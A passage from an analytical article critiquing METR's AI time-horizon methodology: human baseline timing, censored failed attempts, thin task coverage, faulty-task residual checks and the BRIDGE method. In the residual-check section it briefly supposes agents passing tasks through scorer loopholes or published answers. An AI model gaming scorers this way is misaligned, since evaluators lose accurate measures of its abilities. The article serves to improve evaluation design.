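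From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon therefore grew by a factor almost ten times as large on SWE-bench as on METR's own tasks, or more than three extra doublings. Across the models of 2024, horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench and every 143 days on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the short labels may explain the difference. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain all of it.

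The same error in the shortest label could make task length seem to hardly matter on an ordinary benchmark. The midpoints of the two labels, 3.9 minutes and two hours, are nearly five doublings apart, while the measured times, 33 minutes and about two and a half hours, are just over two doublings apart. If each real doubling multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, as on METR's suite, each doubling in the labeled times would seem to multiply them by only 1.3. That is close to the cutoff in METR's cross-domain comparison, which excluded benchmarks where this factor was below 1.28 for most models.

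### How to count failed attempts

Measured times can also mislead if they leave out the people who failed. Suppose that five people attempt a task. Three succeed, after 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two give up after 8 hours. The two failures are censored attempts, which show only that each person needed more than eight hours. There are several ways to calculate a length from these five attempts:

| Method | Result | Meaning |
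|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successful times | 2.9 hours | Typical time for people who succeeded |
| Geometric mean of all five, with 8 hours as a lower bound for each failure | At least 4.3 hours | Lowest possible typical time for the whole group |
| Total hours divided by the number of successes | 8.3 hours | Work an employer would pay for per completed task |

METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, which shows how long a successful attempt takes. This mean excludes people who didn't finish, so an employer who allows 2.9 hours for the job overlooks the two in five who would still be working after eight hours.

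The 4.3-hour figure assumes that everyone would have succeeded eventually. It is a minimum because it treats the two people who failed as if they had been about to finish. A statistical model can estimate how much longer they would have needed. If people's times vary as much as METR estimated in its March analysis, the best estimate of the task's length is about 5.3 hours.

The 8.3-hour figure is useful for estimating costs, and METR made a similar adjustment for the mock AIME. But the figure already includes the failure rate, so it is unsuitable for testing whether people fail longer tasks more often. If every attempt takes three hours, a task that 90% of people complete requires 3.3 hours per success and one that 20% complete requires 15, so the harder task looks much longer even though the attempts took the same time.

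Early departures are hard to correct for. If the two people had left after 20 minutes, using those times as lower bounds would give a minimum of 1.2 hours, which is correct but too low to be useful. The statistical model would give about 2.9 hours, the same as using the successes alone, because leaving after 20 minutes is almost no evidence about a task that takes hours. The model also assumes that people leave for reasons unrelated to their progress. But METR's pay scheme encouraged people to leave when an attempt was going badly, so even the corrected lengths may be too short.

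### The November 2026 reanalysis

In a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler counted METR's failed human attempts, which raised estimated AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimates rose because many of the tasks the agents had passed now had longer recorded lengths, while the agents' results stayed the same.

The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 47% increase is just over half a doubling, whereas METR's horizons had doubled nearly 12 times. Even if the correction applied fully to the newest model and not at all to the oldest, it would add only about 5% to the number of doublings.

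A systematic error in the human times has a larger effect on the horizons themselves. For example, METR's baseliners might all be faster than typical professionals, or all slower. When ErnestScribbler assumed a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people, horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 110 minutes could then be as short as 48 minutes or as long as 4.2 hours. The doubling time would stay the same, because multiplying every length by the same number doesn't change the ratios between them.

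Stronger baseliners may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this. If they did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones. Suppose one-minute tasks have the correct length, but tasks recorded as eight hours would take typical professionals 2.3 times as long. The two lengths would then be 10.1 doublings apart instead of 8.9. If an AI system's recorded horizon rose from one minute to eight hours, its true horizon would have doubled more times in the same period, so the true doubling time would be about 12% shorter than METR's figures suggest.

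An analyst could test this by comparing people on tasks that several of them had tried, but would need to know who attempted which task. ErnestScribbler asked METR for that data. The test might still be imprecise, because HCAST's 140 baseliners made only about four attempts each.

### People fail longer tasks more often

METR's data pass this check across the whole suite, but that comparison mixes different kinds of tasks, so evaluators should also compare length bands within one suite. This requires many attempts:

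| Fall in human success between two bands | Attempts needed in each band |
|---|---|
| From 70% to 40% | About 40 |
| From 60% to 45% | About 170 |

These numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, if every attempt is independent. Attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, so more attempts are needed in practice. The roughly 460 HCAST attempts in the 2025 data would be enough to compare two or three broad bands, but not to plot a detailed curve. Even four attempts at each of TH1.1's 31 tasks of eight hours or more would total only 124.

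Evaluators should record why each attempt ended, because people also fail when they get bored or leave for better-paid work. They can then compare completion rates with time ratings again, excluding the people who left early. If completion rates no longer fall as the rated time increases, the ratings may still be correct, but the original failures were a poor measure of difficulty.

Averaging only the successful times can also weaken the relation, because some difficult long tasks will be placed in shorter bands. Lengths estimated with a model that accounts for censored attempts are better suited to this check.

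If human success still doesn't fall with length, the ratings may be wrong, or the short tasks may be hard for another reason, such as tricky wording. Measured times for a few tasks in each band can help distinguish these explanations.

### Every length band has enough timed tasks

A benchmark with hundreds of tasks can still have very few at the lengths that matter most. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had 14 tasks between one and four hours long, only six of which took more than two hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at the one- to two-hour tasks but failed every attempt at the six longer ones.

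Most of those six tasks were cybersecurity contests. According to the essay, Anthropic may have been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity, so the sudden drop could be due to the tasks' subject rather than their length. Chance could also explain it. With a one-hour horizon and the steepness of the earlier worked example, the logistic curve predicts about 29% success on a task of nearly three hours. At that rate, a model that either always passes or always fails a given task would have about a 13% chance of failing all six.

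The variation in GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks gives a rough estimate of how many tasks a difficulty band needs. With that much variation, the average success rate in a band of 17 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 68 tasks. Repeating runs on the same tasks reduces the margin much less than adding tasks does.

In the discussion of the essay, a participant estimated horizons using only tasks close to each candidate length, instead of fitting one curve to the whole range. This gave somewhat more uncertain estimates but a similar overall growth trend. One of the 2025 paper's main authors agreed that the number and range of tasks were among the main reasons to interpret time horizons cautiously. Having few tasks at some lengths therefore weakens claims about a particular model more than claims about the long-term trend.

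The lengths also need to come from timed attempts. Kwa and colleagues relied on researchers' estimates for 21 of 169 tasks, or 12%. In TH1.1, the share without a usable measured time was 29%, and the problem was worst among the longest tasks:

| Tasks of eight hours or more | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 14 | 31 |
| With measured human times | 6 | 5 |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the number with measured times fell by one. The other 26 have estimated lengths. METR gives a factor-of-four range for a single estimate. If the errors are independent, they would largely cancel out across 26 tasks, and the typical length would usually be correct to within a factor of about 1.3. But if the researchers tend to underestimate long tasks, averaging won't correct that bias.

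Timing those 26 tasks would be expensive. At a 40% success rate, getting three successes on each task would take seven or eight attempts on average. Even if each attempt lasted only eight hours, that would be about 1,560 hours of work, or $78,000 to $156,000 at HCAST's hourly rates before bonuses. Kwa told abstractapplic that cost also limited the number of tasks.

### Difficulty estimates in TH2

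METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds even longer tasks. Its first appendix covers difficulty estimation and baselining. Most of TH1.1's longest tasks had no measured human time, so Newsroom America's report that people had completed the tasks METR gives to models, and that their times determined the difficulty, is too simple as a general account of METR's method.

For very long tasks, it is hard to avoid estimating human completion times instead of measuring them. If people succeed at a 100-hour task 40% of the time, recording three successes would cost about $75,000 at $100 an hour. Timing dozens of these tasks would cost millions of dollars and take months.

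Evaluators can still check the estimates against human data by having the estimators also rate shorter tasks that people have already completed, with the measured times hidden from the estimators. If they usually guess half the measured time, their estimates for longer tasks are probably too low as well, though the size of the error may differ. The estimators shouldn't see the AI results either, because they might give a longer time to any task that agents fail. The ratings would then reflect how hard the tasks are for AI, even if human completion times didn't.

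### Large residuals and faulty tasks

After checking the times, evaluators can fit a curve to the AI results and inspect the tasks furthest from it. A large residual may show a real difference between people and AI systems, but it may also be due to a fault:

| Result | Faults to look for |
|---|---|
| People pass a short task, but every AI system fails | Unclear instructions, or a file or tool missing from the agent's environment |
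| Weak AI systems pass a long task | A loophole in the scorer, a published answer or an inflated task length |
| People and AI systems all fail a short task | A scorer that rejects correct work |

Reading the runs usually helps to distinguish a fault from a real difficulty, as it did with the misnamed report in METR's document-search task.

When METR revised its original suite, it removed or updated 68 tasks (40% of the suite), mostly because of faults in their descriptions or scoring. It changed the definitions of 27 tasks, the human time estimates of 13, and both for another 13. METR doesn't report how many of the faulty tasks had large residuals, so we can't tell how well this check would have found them.

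Nguyen and Fithian's plot of human time against AI difficulty makes unusual tasks easier to find, because each point combines the results of 26 AI systems. Their statistical model also separates the effect of a task's family from the deviation of the task itself. If every task in a family is unexpectedly hard, the fault may be in shared instructions or scoring code, but if only one task stands out, that task is worth checking first.

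Inspecting only the tasks that don't fit the curve can create a false relation between length and difficulty. Suppose a suite has 100 short tasks and 100 long ones, and agents succeed on 60% of the sound tasks in both groups. Ten tasks in each group have broken scorers that mark every attempt as failed, so the observed success rate is 54% for both. If evaluators examine only the short tasks that agents fail, they will remove the ten broken short tasks and leave the ten broken long ones. The success rate will then be 60% on short tasks and 54% on long ones, although length has no effect.

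Evaluators can avoid this by inspecting failures at every length, including failures on long tasks that seem to fit the curve. They should also inspect some successes, since a loophole can make an agent's result look normal. When they retime a task because of its residual, they should normally combine the new times with the old ones, because keeping whichever time fits the curve better would make the check worthless.

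### BRIDGE as a reverse check

Liu and colleagues' method, BRIDGE, infers human times from AI results, which would let evaluators check a benchmark without timing anyone. It counts an AI model as successful on a task if the model passes at least half of its runs. It then estimates model ability and task difficulty together, and uses METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes.

BRIDGE estimates the ability of models as well as the difficulty of tasks. This matters because only 51% of the combinations of model and task had results. If only strong models attempted a task, its average success rate would make it look easy, but BRIDGE can adjust for their strength. A simpler method that used average success rates greatly underestimated the completion times for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges.

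BRIDGE's difficulty estimates were stable when Liu and colleagues removed half of the available results and fitted the model again. The new estimates had a rank correlation of more than 0.97 with the originals. The method therefore doesn't need complete data, but its inferred times could still be wrong. For example, a task with a broken scorer will look very hard whichever results the researchers remove.

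On Cybench, 92.3% of BRIDGE's predictions were between half and twice the first solver's time. That percentage could mean 12 of 13 challenges, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39, so the sample may have been small. The R² was 0.45, which is low when most predictions are this close. Either a few predictions were very far off, or the measured times covered a fairly narrow range. If the range was narrow, guessing the same intermediate time for every challenge might have put about four in five guesses between half and twice the measured time.

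Liu and colleagues checked whether BRIDGE put each SWE-bench Verified task in the difficulty band that annotators had chosen. BRIDGE matched the bands better than the average success rate or estimates from the language models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. But a prediction for a task in the easiest band counted as correct only if it was under 15 minutes, and contractors had taken longer than that on three of the four such tasks they attempted. BRIDGE gets its scale from METR's suite, where the baseliners had no special knowledge of a task, so it should predict times for newcomers. The annotators' labels are meant for engineers who know the code, so agreement with them is weak evidence that BRIDGE predicts newcomers' times.

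MLE-bench, a benchmark based on machine-learning competitions, is an even weaker test of BRIDGE's time estimates. BRIDGE estimated that submitting a valid entry takes less time than scoring above the median or winning a medal. But an agent needs a valid entry to do either, so its success rate for valid entries can't be lower than its rate for the other two. Almost any method based on success rates would therefore rank submitting a valid entry as easiest.

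The method also risks circular reasoning. To derive the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, Liu and colleagues assume that AI ability, as they measure it, rises steadily over time. They combine this with METR's finding that the logarithm of the time horizon also rises steadily, and conclude that the two should be linearly related. They later use BRIDGE to estimate that horizons double about every six months, and present this as independent support for METR's trend.

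BRIDGE's support for METR's results is only partly independent. BRIDGE includes AI results from other benchmarks, which could have given a different growth rate, and the straight line fits METR's tasks well. But BRIDGE's scale comes from METR's human times, so if all of METR's task lengths were half what they should be, BRIDGE's horizons would be too. If only the long tasks had the wrong lengths, BRIDGE's horizons would be skewed in the same way.

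Using BRIDGE's inferred times to test whether AI systems fail more often on longer tasks is entirely circular. BRIDGE assigns a task a longer time because AI systems fail it, so the inferred times must show this relation even if real human times don't.

BRIDGE is safer for choosing which tasks to time. An evaluator could compare its predictions with the ratings and have people attempt the tasks where the two differ by a factor of four or more. The evaluator would also need to time some tasks where they agree, because a rating and a prediction can both be wrong in the same way. If people finish a task in the rated time but BRIDGE predicted a much longer one, the evaluator should keep the rating and investigate why AI systems fail at the task.
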